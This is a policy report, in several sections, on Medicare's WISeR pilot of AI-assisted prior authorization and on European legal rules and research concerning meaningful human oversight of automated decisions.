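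The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, calls the pilot WISeR, short for Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction, and plans to run it through 2031. *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) reports that the pilot covers 13 services the government considers prone to fraud or misuse, including epidural injections for back pain. CMS postponed two services in April, one of them deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease, according to Georgetown CHIR's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination*. PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States* cites an estimate that the pilot would cover 207,500 people in its first year.

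### Two routes to payment

CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) describes two ways for doctors to get paid. The first is to request approval before treating the patient. The contractor uses software and clinicians to compare the request and its supporting documents with Medicare's existing coverage criteria. It should typically answer within three days, but has only two if waiting could endanger the patient's life or health. An approval lasts 120 days.

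If the company refuses, it must send a letter explaining why. The doctor can add documents and resubmit the request as often as they like. When resubmitting, the doctor can also ask to discuss the case with a clinician who has expertise in the relevant specialty.

The second route is for the doctor or hospital to treat the patient first and then send in the claim. Medicare's regional contractor, which normally processes and pays claims, holds it while the WISeR company asks for the medical records. The doctor or hospital has 45 days to send them, and the company then decides within three days. This avoids delaying care, but the doctor or hospital may not be paid for the treatment.

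### Why only refusals need a clinician

On the first route, software can approve a request without human review. CMS requires a clinician's review only before a refusal, where a mistake can leave a patient in pain. Limiting review in this way also saves time. If a company receives 10,000 requests and its software approves 7,000, clinicians who spend ten minutes on each request would need 500 hours to review the rest, compared with nearly 1,700 hours to review them all.

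A wrongful approval usually just wastes money, but it can harm a patient who has an unnecessary operation. No clinician has to check for wrongful approvals. CMS relies on its payment terms to discourage them, because the companies earn nothing from approvals. Those terms also give the companies a financial reason to refuse too much, so the clinician is the main check against excessive refusals. But the companies employ these clinicians themselves, according to a CMS fact sheet.

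The rule also means that if software approves all the straightforward requests, clinicians see only the ones it didn't approve. A clinician who knows this may start out expecting to refuse, much as volunteers in the face-matching experiment were more likely to see a match when the faces were labelled a match. A company could test for this by mixing in some requests that its software would approve, without telling the clinicians which ones.

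Some requests can also fail without a medical judgement about whether the treatment is necessary. A company can dismiss a request because the patient's Medicare number or the billing details are missing. On the second route, CMS tells the regional contractor to deny a claim if the records don't arrive within 45 days. These rules are reasonable, since a clinician can't assess an empty file, but a patient whose clinic makes a clerical mistake may not get the protection that the human review rule seems to provide.

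CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* says that a clinician reviews every claim on the second route if the records arrive, including claims that Medicare ends up paying. The same injection for the same patient could therefore get a clinician's review if the doctor treats first but not if the doctor asks for approval first.

### The first months in six states

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, sued CMS in March 2026 for records about the pilot and published about 1,000 pages in September. *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment* (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026) announced the release of over 800 more pages on October 27. The second batch includes letters that CMS sent to four of the six companies between January and March. Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* describes those letters and the replies from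 two companies.

| State | Company | What happened to requests |
|---|---|---|
| Oklahoma | Humata Health | The company says it approves 88% at once and sends the rest to a doctor and a nurse |
| Texas | Cohere Health | About 62% approved on first submission |
| Ohio | Innovaccer | The company planned to approve everything until its software was ready |
| Washington | Virtix Health | More refusals than approvals in the first three months |
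| New Jersey | Genzeon | 459 cases awaiting a decision letter on February 6 |
| Arizona | Zyter | CMS learned in late February that no decision letters had gone out |

About a month before the launch, Innovaccer warned CMS that its software lacked some functions and that it hadn't had time to test the whole system with doctors. It also complained of changing requirements. CMS did not delay the start, so the company said it would approve every request automatically until the system was finished. This complied with the rule on human review because there were no refusals to review. It also protected patients from wrongful refusals, but it meant the company would not try to find unnecessary treatment.

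Automatic approval didn't guarantee a quick answer. Innovaccer's online portal was due to open on January 5. CMS extended the deadline to February 5, but the portal still wasn't working by then. In March, Ohio doctors described patients who had waited weeks in pain. One doctor said cases had gone more than a month and a half without the tracking number that doctors need to bill Medicare. If Innovaccer was still approving everything then, a clinician's judgement played no part in those delays. CMS demanded a plan to correct the problems and threatened to withhold payment.

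The number of refusals was the main concern in Washington. EFF found that Virtix and one other company together refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months. On March 17, CMS wrote to Virtix about complaints from doctors, blank or incomplete decision letters, and refusal patterns that made CMS question whether the company was following its guidance. An incomplete letter makes a wrongful refusal harder to correct because the doctor doesn't know what to add.

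A high refusal rate doesn't prove that Virtix was wrong. CMS chose these services because it suspected overuse, and many doctors were new to the paperwork. The count may also include several refusals of the same patient's request. But Virtix would need a good explanation for refusing most requests when Humata says it approves 88% immediately.

Washington's hospitals also reported long waits. In an April survey of 16 hospitals, published by Senator Cantwell's office, approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures that patients used to have within about two weeks. The survey isn't neutral evidence, because hospitals bear the cost of the extra paperwork and have reason to object to it. But it is consistent with CMS's own records, which show that one request somewhere in the pilot went unanswered for 83 days.

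The problems in New Jersey and Arizona were delays in telling people the result. In New Jersey, some of Genzeon's 459 cases had waited 23 days for a letter, when the limit was three. Genzeon accepted full responsibility and said it had fixed most of the causes. In Arizona, Zyter blamed technical faults and a late start, since it had joined the pilot about a month after the others. It said its clinical reviews were unaffected and that it was meeting its deadlines by February 28, the day after CMS wrote to it.

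Zyter may be right about its reviews, but a doctor who never receives an approval can't safely rely on it. According to PYMNTS, some Arizona doctors who had Zyter's approval still weren't paid, because Medicare's tracking number often came days later. A careful clinician at Zyter couldn't have prevented this.

Oklahoma and Texas allow a slightly better comparison because the same regional contractor, Novitas, pays Medicare claims in both, so local coverage policies are unlikely to explain much of the difference. Humata's immediate approval rate is 26 percentage points higher than Cohere's rate for first submissions, and Humata's figure leaves out any request that its doctor and nurse later approved. But both figures come from the companies and may cover different months. Doctors in the two states may also request different procedures, or send better records in one state than in the other.

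Even with a high approval rate, some patients face delays and extra travel. Tahir describes Bill Curry, an Oklahoma cattle farmer who had driven two and a half hours to Oklahoma City every quarter for a spinal injection. In February he arrived to learn that he needed approval first, and he had to come back about a month later, for a total of ten hours of driving.

Differences in approval rates could also last. CMS planned to begin exempting doctors in July 2026 if at least 90% of their requests were approved. This would spare doctors with good records needless paperwork. But if one company refuses more requests than another for reasons unrelated to the patients, equally careful doctors would find it harder to qualify in that company's state.

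### From 62% to 84% in Texas

PYMNTS, citing Washington Post Intelligence, reports that Cohere approves about 62% of requests on first submission and that the share reaches 84% after physician review. These figures describe two stages of handling requests, not a change over time. Brian Covino, the company's chief medical officer, does expect approval rates to improve as doctors learn which documents to send.

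Out of 1,000 requests, Cohere would approve 620 at first and another 220, or 58% of the remaining 380, after a physician's review. The other 160 would not be approved.

The implications for human review depend on when the physician stepped in. If it was during the compulsory review before a refusal, Cohere's clinicians rejected the software's advice more often than they accepted it, which would suggest that they were reading the files and that the software was too strict. But "first submission" suggests that some of the 220 were resubmitted with extra documents after a refusal. In those cases, the doctor's office may have fixed the paperwork, and the first reviewer may have been right to refuse what was in the file. The rise from 62% to 84% is therefore not an override rate, although it may include some overrides.

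The timing of human review also affects how long patients wait. A clinician who approves a request before a refusal is sent may add only a few hours, whereas a resubmission starts another three-day wait. In *WISeR Online Prior Auth Process for Original Medicare Shows Promise*, a March article for the Texas Medical Association, West reports Cohere's statement that it approves most online requests in real time. That is consistent with a first-stage approval rate of 62%, but it doesn't show how long the other 38% of requests will take.

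Medicare Advantage plans, the government-funded private alternative to traditional Medicare, fully or partly approved more than 92% of prior authorization requests in 2024. Cohere's 84% is lower, but the comparison isn't a fair test of its reviewers because Medicare Advantage plans review a much wider range of care, while WISeR covers only services that CMS already regarded as suspect.

### How a refusal earns money

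CMS pays each company a share of the spending that its refusals avoid. For a refusal before treatment, CMS starts with a regional benchmark, which is the average amount Medicare spends when a patient receives that service. It then applies a discount, the company's payment rate and an adjustment for quality. In symbols, the payment is

*P* = *B* × *d* × *r* × *q*

where *B* is the benchmark, *d* is the share left after the discount, *r* is the payment rate and *q* is the quality adjustment. For a claim refused after treatment, CMS replaces the benchmark with the amount Medicare would have paid on that claim.

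The quality adjustment depends on how accurate and prompt the company's decisions are. CMS presents it as a safeguard against wrongful refusals, but the records EFF obtained show that a low score reduces payments by only 5% to 10%. EFF also says companies can earn up to 20% of the savings, according to Courthouse News.

In an invented example, a service is worth $5,000 after the discount, and the company's rate is 20%. Each refusal that stands earns the company $1,000, or $900 with the largest quality penalty. A careful company correctly refuses 1,000 requests and earns $1 million. A careless one refuses the same 1,000 and another 200 that it should have approved. If all 1,200 refusals stand, it earns $1.08 million even with the largest penalty.

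The result changes if doctors challenge the wrongful refusals. CMS doesn't pay for a refusal that a company reverses on resubmission or that the doctor or patient overturns on appeal. If half of the 200 wrongful refusals are reversed or overturned, the careless company earns $990,000, slightly less than the careful one. It must also pay to handle every resubmission. CMS pays only once for each patient and service, so a company can't earn more by refusing the same request repeatedly.

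CMS cites these rules in defending the pilot, and they are probably a stronger deterrent than the quality penalty. The agency also says it audits decisions and can withhold all payment or remove a company from the pilot. But the deterrent depends on doctors continuing to contest refusals. A large hospital may have staff who resubmit every refused request, while a small clinic without such staff may give up or offer the patient something else. A company would then profit most from wrongly refusing requests from small clinics.

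Resubmission also puts the company's clinician in an awkward position, because the company loses its payment for the case if the clinician decides that the first refusal was wrong. This need not affect the decision if the clinician earns a fixed salary and has no target for refusals. But a company that tracked its clinicians' refusal rates or rewarded them for savings would give them the same incentive to refuse that it has.

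The payment formula can't by itself explain why the states differed, since all six companies work under it. Innovaccer planned to approve every request even though approvals earned it nothing. Virtix may have refused many requests because of the formula, or because its software or reviewers applied Medicare's criteria strictly. Comparing how reviewers at both companies decide the same files from the two states would help separate these explanations.

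### The audit office's finding and Congress

Four Democratic senators asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit office, whether CMS should have sent its plan to Congress before starting the pilot. The answer depended on whether the July 2025 notice announcing WISeR counted as a rule. The health department, which oversees CMS, argued that the notice was only guidance. The department also said that companies join voluntarily and that Medicare's coverage criteria have not changed.

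GAO rejected this argument in *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (May 12, 2026). Companies can choose whether to take part, but doctors in the six states who provide the listed services cannot avoid a company's review. Before the pilot, fewer than 1% of Medicare claims had any manual review of this kind.

GAO also found that the notice "effectively transfers decision-making authority" over these claims to the companies. The regional contractors still issue the formal approval or denial, but they must follow the company's answer, so their involvement doesn't give patients a second opinion. At least until the case reaches an appeal, only someone inside the company can change the decision.

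The change also altered the reviewers' financial incentives. CMS pays the regional contractors for the cost of their reviews, so a refusal earns them no more than an approval. Medicare has paid other contractors a share of the money they recover, but those contractors check claims that Medicare has already paid. A WISeR company can earn its share by stopping a procedure from going ahead.

GAO's legal question was only whether the new reviewers, technology and payments could affect the result. It did not find that any company had wrongly refused care. It acknowledged the requirement for a licensed clinician and said the pilot's eventual effect on decisions was unclear.

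The finding let senators try to repeal the pilot under the Congressional Review Act, which gives Congress a special procedure for rejecting agency rules. In July the Senate voted 50 to 46 along party lines against taking up a repeal resolution from the Democrat Ron Wyden. But Republicans were not united behind the pilot. A month earlier, the Republican-led House Appropriations Committee had approved a spending bill that would bar federal money for it (Olsen, 2026, *House committee takes step toward blocking Medicare AI prior authorization pilot*).

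That bill stalled, and Congress passed a temporary spending law that left WISeR running. By early December 2026, Congress had not ended the pilot. The temporary law expires on December 11, so the next spending bill could include a ban. Hanson notes that Democrats take control of both chambers on January 3.

### Why lower use would not show that refusals were right

Medicare can easily count how many people receive a service before and after the pilot's launch. In October 2026, the medical journal *JAMA* published a study of service use under it. But CMS could not tell from a fall in use whether its contractors were refusing the right patients.

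If the number of injections in a state falls from 1,000 a month to 800, the company may have refused 200 injections that would have done no good. Or it may have refused 60 useless injections and 60 useful ones, while the other 80 patients were still waiting or had doctors who never requested one. Medicare's spending would fall by about the same amount either way. The first months of the pilot are especially hard to interpret, because a backlog reduces use even if the company eventually approves every request.

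Comparing Ohio with states outside the pilot could help show how much the paperwork alone reduces care. If Innovaccer approved everything as planned, any fall in use during that period can't be the result of refusals based on medical need. It would have to come from delays, from doctors who decided not to request approval, or from something unrelated to WISeR. The paperwork might prevent unnecessary procedures that doctors didn't want to justify, but it could also keep patients from getting care because their clinics had too few staff to complete the forms.

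Independent specialists would have to read the files to judge the refusals. They should also read some approvals, because a company could avoid wrongful refusals by approving everything. CMS already audits decisions and scores each company's accuracy. Publishing those scores by state, with the number of files each is based on, would help outsiders more than another count of approvals.

Outsiders also need to know how the clinicians work. The figures that EFF highlighted in September cover waits, refusals and payments. Neither these figures nor the letters Hanson describes include the reviewers' specialties, how long they spend on each case or how often they overrule the software.

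Reviewers' specialties matter because CMS's documents differ slightly on the expertise they require. West quotes a requirement for a clinician "with relevant clinical expertise" before any refusal. CMS's account of the payment formula asks only for an appropriately licensed reviewer at that stage. The guide for the companies specifies expertise in the condition when a doctor requests a discussion on resubmission, but not for the review before a refusal. A nurse who knows Medicare's rules could probably spot a missing scan, but might be less able to judge whether an unusual patient needs a nerve stimulator.

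Review times and override rates would be most useful together. If Virtix's clinicians spent 15 minutes on each file and often approved what the software had marked for refusal, its high refusal rate would seem more likely to reflect a strict reading of the criteria. If they spent 30 seconds and almost never disagreed, the company would be meeting the rule much as Cigna's doctors allegedly did. The companies and CMS should be able to get both figures from the review software, if it records when a clinician opens a file and what the software recommended.

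CMS may want to extend the pilot before it has good answers. In a June 2025 planning document, one of the records EFF released, CMS considered adding services that need quicker decisions, including air ambulance transport, cancer treatment and MRI scans. Waiting several weeks for any of these could do far more harm than a late injection for back pain.

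## European rules on who may review and how

Medicare's six contractors worked very differently under one rule on human review. The European Union is also setting common rules, but on a larger scale, with regulations that apply directly to employers, banks, hospitals and public offices in 27 countries. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, restricts decisions that software makes alone. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, also describes what reviewers must be able to do and what qualifies them for the job, but the EU has postponed those duties until at least December 2027.

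### When a person's involvement counts

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. Refusing someone a benefit or a loan would normally qualify. An organisation may still automate such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, a law permits it or the person explicitly consents. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for a human to intervene afterwards.

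The restriction doesn't apply if a person takes a real part in the decision, which gives organisations a reason to appoint a reviewer who does very little. Guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities try to prevent this. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation paper from the Dutch data protection authority (AP), explains that an organisation can't escape Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". The reviewer's part must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture", which means the reviewer needs the competence and authority to change the decision and must consider all the relevant information.

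Courts have started to examine what such reviewers do. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal heard a case from drivers whom Uber had accused of fraud and removed from its app. Uber said its staff had reviewed the decisions, but the court found their role little more than symbolic. That December, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a German credit agency, SCHUFA, could itself be making an automated decision when it produced a score on which a lender drew strongly. AP also cites an Austrian administrative court, which held that an organisation must train and instruct its reviewers so that they don't adopt an algorithm's results uncritically. These rulings make it risky for organisations to have reviewers merely sign off on decisions, but they don't specify how long a meaningful review takes.

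### What the AI Act adds

The AI Act divides responsibility between the supplier of a high-risk system and the organisation that uses it. Article 14 is mainly about the supplier, which must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Reviewers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
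- ignore, override or reverse the output
- stop the system safely

A supplier can build and test a stop button and display a warning about automation bias, but it can't control whether a tired reviewer at another organisation heeds the warning.

Article 14 has a stricter rule for systems that identify people at a distance, such as facial recognition. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This resembles Detroit's requirement for two examiners, although EU or national law can exempt the police from the rule as disproportionate.

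Article 26 requires the user of a high-risk system to follow the supplier's instructions and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Before first using such a system, most public bodies must also assess its effects on fundamental rights and describe how human oversight will work. Yorke (2026), in *Beyond accuracy*, points out that a public body that builds its own system on a bought-in model may also have the supplier's duties.

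The EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes decisions about public benefits, hiring and credit. But the Act covers only AI, which excludes software that just follows rules written by people. A list of accepted codes like Cigna's would probably fall outside the Act, while Article 22 of the GDPR applies to automated processing of any kind.

These duties were due to start on August 2, 2026. Less than a week earlier, an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, came into force and moved the date. According to NetLaw's *The EU's AI Act is already changing*, the date moved because many organisations were still waiting for technical standards on how to comply. The new dates below are from Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules*.

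| Duty | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | Applies |
| AI Act Articles 14 and 26, for stand-alone systems such as those used in benefits, hiring and credit | Start on December 2, 2027 |
| The same articles, for systems built into regulated products such as medical devices | Start on August 2, 2028 |

Systems already in use may have longer, since the original Act gave public authorities until August 2030 to make theirs comply. The delay has not satisfied critics who think the Act is too demanding. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and says they mainly provide more time. Someone who loses a benefit in December 2026 can invoke Article 22 but can't yet insist on the trained reviewer that Article 26 will require.

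### Twelve mistaken assumptions

In September 2025, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, published *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*, a paper on why oversight often disappoints. The paper describes 12 assumptions that organisations make about technology, reviewers and how the two work together, but offers no legal interpretation.

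Organisations make two of these assumptions about the technology: that a system will meet only the conditions its designers expected, and that it will pass unusual cases to a person. A benefits system could do this when a claimant's income records conflict, but only if somebody has designed it to recognise the conflict and stop.

Seven more assumptions concern people and software together. Organisations assume that a recommendation doesn't influence the person who reads it, that a decision isn't automated if a person makes it, and that people and machines combined do better than either alone. They also expect explanations to help reviewers catch mistakes. In an experiment with 220 clinicians choosing antidepressants, wrong recommendations with simple, limited explanations made the clinicians' choices significantly less accurate. Organisations may also treat review as a remedy for a poor system.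 Where staff rely heavily on recommendations, the EDPS suggests that the organisation take precautions as if the system were deciding alone.

The other two assumptions in this group are that reviewers have the authority to disagree and a practical way to do it. Advisers in Poland's job centres lacked a practical way to disagree and, in some places, the authority. Between 2014 and 2019 an algorithm sorted jobseekers into three categories that determined how much help they received. Advisers could change the category but rarely did. They had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to intervene, and some local managers discouraged changes or banned them. AP adds that the system recorded every change, and that a trainer had warned staff that the ministry would check and they would "have to explain themselves".

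Finally, organisations assume that reviewers know what to do, are able to do it and have the right intentions. The last assumption was wrong in Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent debt notices to welfare recipients from 2016 to 2019. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but many sent them without a proper review because managers had set volume targets.

A recent study by the European Commission's research centre suggests that qualified staff may put their employer first even without such a target. In the study, 1,400 professionals made hiring or lending decisions. Some saw recommendations from a system designed to reduce discrimination, some saw recommendations from a system that wasn't, and others saw none. The professionals were no more inclined to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and tended to favour the company's interests over fairness. Article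 26's requirements for competence, training and authority wouldn't necessarily change this tendency.

EDPS also describes an outside audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence. Police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. To tell whether they were checking carefully, an auditor would need to know how often they agreed with the system when it was wrong.

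### Time, workload, information and disagreement

The Dutch regulator issued its paper as a draft for comment in March 2025 and describes it as a tool rather than a checklist. Its most useful part is a long set of practical questions for organisations. The two regulators agree on most points, but the Dutch questions are easier to answer with a number or a record.

| | EDPS | AP |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Enough to assess the context; a judgement takes longer than a simple check | Less time makes review less meaningful, but no single figure suits every decision |
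| Workload | Avoid overloading reviewers | How many cases does a reviewer assess each day, and is there a minimum? |
| Information | Reasons and a measure of confidence, without too much detail | Can reviewers see, correct or add to the data, or contact the person? |
| Power to disagree | Staff must not fear consequences for an override | How often do reviewers override, how easy is it, and what happens to them afterwards? |

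The Dutch examples show why reviewers need time to gather information. An algorithm may flag a case as possible fraud because somebody misplaced a comma in an amount, or because an address is missing. A human reviewer would quickly recognise the typing error. The address might be missing because it is officially protected, but the reviewer may have to contact the person to find out, which takes time and permission.

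On competence, AP asks whether reviewers have basic knowledge of statistics, know how the algorithm reaches its results and could make the decision without it. Few people may have both this technical knowledge and expertise in a field such as medicine, so the regulator suggests in some cases using a team of subject specialists and people who understand the algorithm.

It also proposes ways to test reviewers. An organisation can plant misleading data or wrong outputs in the queue and see who notices. Airport security already does something similar by projecting fictional weapons into X-ray images and telling screeners afterwards what they caught or missed. An organisation can also ask reviewers to decide some cases before they see the algorithm's answer, or mix in randomly chosen people whom the algorithm didn't select, so that being in the queue no longer suggests guilt. The Dutch regulator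 warns that monitoring can make reviewers less willing to question an algorithm, so an organisation that counts overrides should explain why.

### Green's objection

Better guidance may not be enough if reviewers can't do what it asks. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions that software makes alone, as Article 22 does, 14 emphasised human discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that none of these approaches gives reliable protection.

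An agency can satisfy the first by adding a nominal reviewer. The second relies on people to recognise when an algorithm is wrong, and most of the research Green cites finds they do this badly. The third adds conditions that sound stricter but have the same weakness. Judges can already override risk scores, and often do so harmfully. Explanations can increase trust in bad advice. Even people who try to consider every factor tend to give more weight to whatever the algorithm measures.

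Green then argues that ineffective review can do harm by making a bad tool look safe. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider a risk score called COMPAS at sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld Eric Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. But a score is useful only if it sometimes changes a sentence, and then it raises the concerns about error and fairness that had troubled the court.

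Human review can also shift blame onto the staff who use a system. After the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams, Detroit's police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work". Green thinks the leaders who chose the system and the companies that supplied it were more responsible than the staff who used it.

He would make an agency justify a tool before using it. The agency would first have to show that the tool isn't a kind that should be banned. It would then consider how much individual judgement the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. If the decision needs a lot of judgement and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide alone. If it needs little and the algorithm is trustworthy, the agency can rely mostly on the software. In the remaining cases people should decide by default, with help from the algorithm only if research shows that it improves their decisions.

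The agency would also have to test the proposed oversight. Researchers would first run a quick, cheap laboratory experiment with members of the public, then repeat it with practitioners. The agency would publish the results with a plan for monitoring reviewers after launch, and the public or an elected body would have to approve the tool. Green's model for a city is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where departments need the council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

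Green's general claim is too pessimistic for some of the evidence. As he acknowledges, Allegheny County's call workers made up for many scores that were too low. The research on bail judges' overrides supports his claim much better. These different results are a good reason to test each tool with the people who will use it.

But practitioners who catch most errors in a quiet laboratory may miss them in an office with a backlog. An approval would therefore be more useful if it specified the caseload, training and time for each review, and lapsed if the office changed them. The AI Act requires a public body to describe its human oversight in advance, but not to show that it works.

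### The case for designing it better

Gaube and colleagues accept that oversight often fails, but think organisations can improve it by defining the work properly. They judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe, which is a more demanding standard than having a qualified person in the post.

They also divide the work into three layers. In a benefits office, a reviewer might correct one claimant's payment, an analyst might track errors across all claimants, and a compliance officer might order changes to the model. This division partly addresses Green's complaint about blame, because it gives people with more power their own duties.

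Gaube and colleagues tried their template on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. It helped them find unclear responsibilities and missing support, but they didn't measure whether it reduced harm. They acknowledge that legal requirements for oversight are hard to turn into tests, and that people who rely on AI may lose the expertise they need to check it. The framework is a plausible plan, but it doesn't yet refute Green's argument.

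EDPS cites research in which people who experienced a system's failures during training showed less automation bias. Green cites findings that training can reduce the bias but not remove it. These results are compatible, and both are reasons to measure what reviewers do after a course instead of counting certificates. When nobody has good evidence, Green would keep the algorithm out of the decision, whereas Gaube and colleagues leave open what to do where effective oversight isn't achievable.

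### Thirty cases a day or 300

Two benefits offices could use the same software and both comply on paper with the European rules, having trained their reviewers, given them written authority to override the model and provided a button for doing so. Yet reviewers in one office might handle 30 cases in a seven-hour day, spending 14 minutes on each, while those in the other handle 300, spending 84 seconds on each.

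| Provision | Could a regulator use it to tell the offices apart? |
|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | Yes, if the evidence shows that the faster review is only a token gesture |
| AI Act Article 14 | Probably not, because the software is the same |
| AI Act Article 26, on staff | Only if "necessary support" includes enough time |
| AI Act Article 26, on instructions | Yes, if the supplier's instructions limit the caseload |
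| Dutch questions on workload | Yes, but they aren't binding |

Neither European law sets a minimum time for a review, nor do the US insurance laws that followed the Cigna reports. The supplier's instructions could set one, since users must follow them. But suppliers have little reason to do this, because telling customers to allow 14 minutes per case would make their product more expensive to use.

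The workload may also depend on technical choices that managers never see. Yorke had one language model sort 1,200 parliamentary questions by topic under eight set-ups, all about equally accurate. A rule that sent low-scoring answers to a person flagged 0.9% of all answers under one set-up and 41% under another. Two offices could therefore adopt the same written rule and need very different numbers of staff. The score didn't always reflect the model's confidence in its final answer, so the exact range may not apply elsewhere. Yorke also analysed 37 British and EU documents on checking AI and found that they don't establish whether organisations can get enough staff, time or expertise.

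Caseload alone wouldn't prove that the faster office is failing, because 84 seconds may be plenty if its reviewers only confirm that a form has a signature. Even 14 minutes may be too short if they are deciding whether to stop a family's income. The Dutch regulator's planted errors would be a better test. If managers added 50 files with known mistakes to each queue, and reviewers caught 40 in the slower office but 15 in the faster one, the faster office would have trouble arguing that its review is meaningful. If both caught 40, the regulator would have less reason to object to the pace.

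A claimant can't run that test and may never learn that a review took 84 seconds. The GDPR requires an organisation to demonstrate that it complies, so a regulator could demand evidence. But neither law expressly requires an office to record how long each review took. The AI Act also lets each country decide to what extent its public authorities can be fined, so the faster office might face no fine even after its duties under the Act begin.
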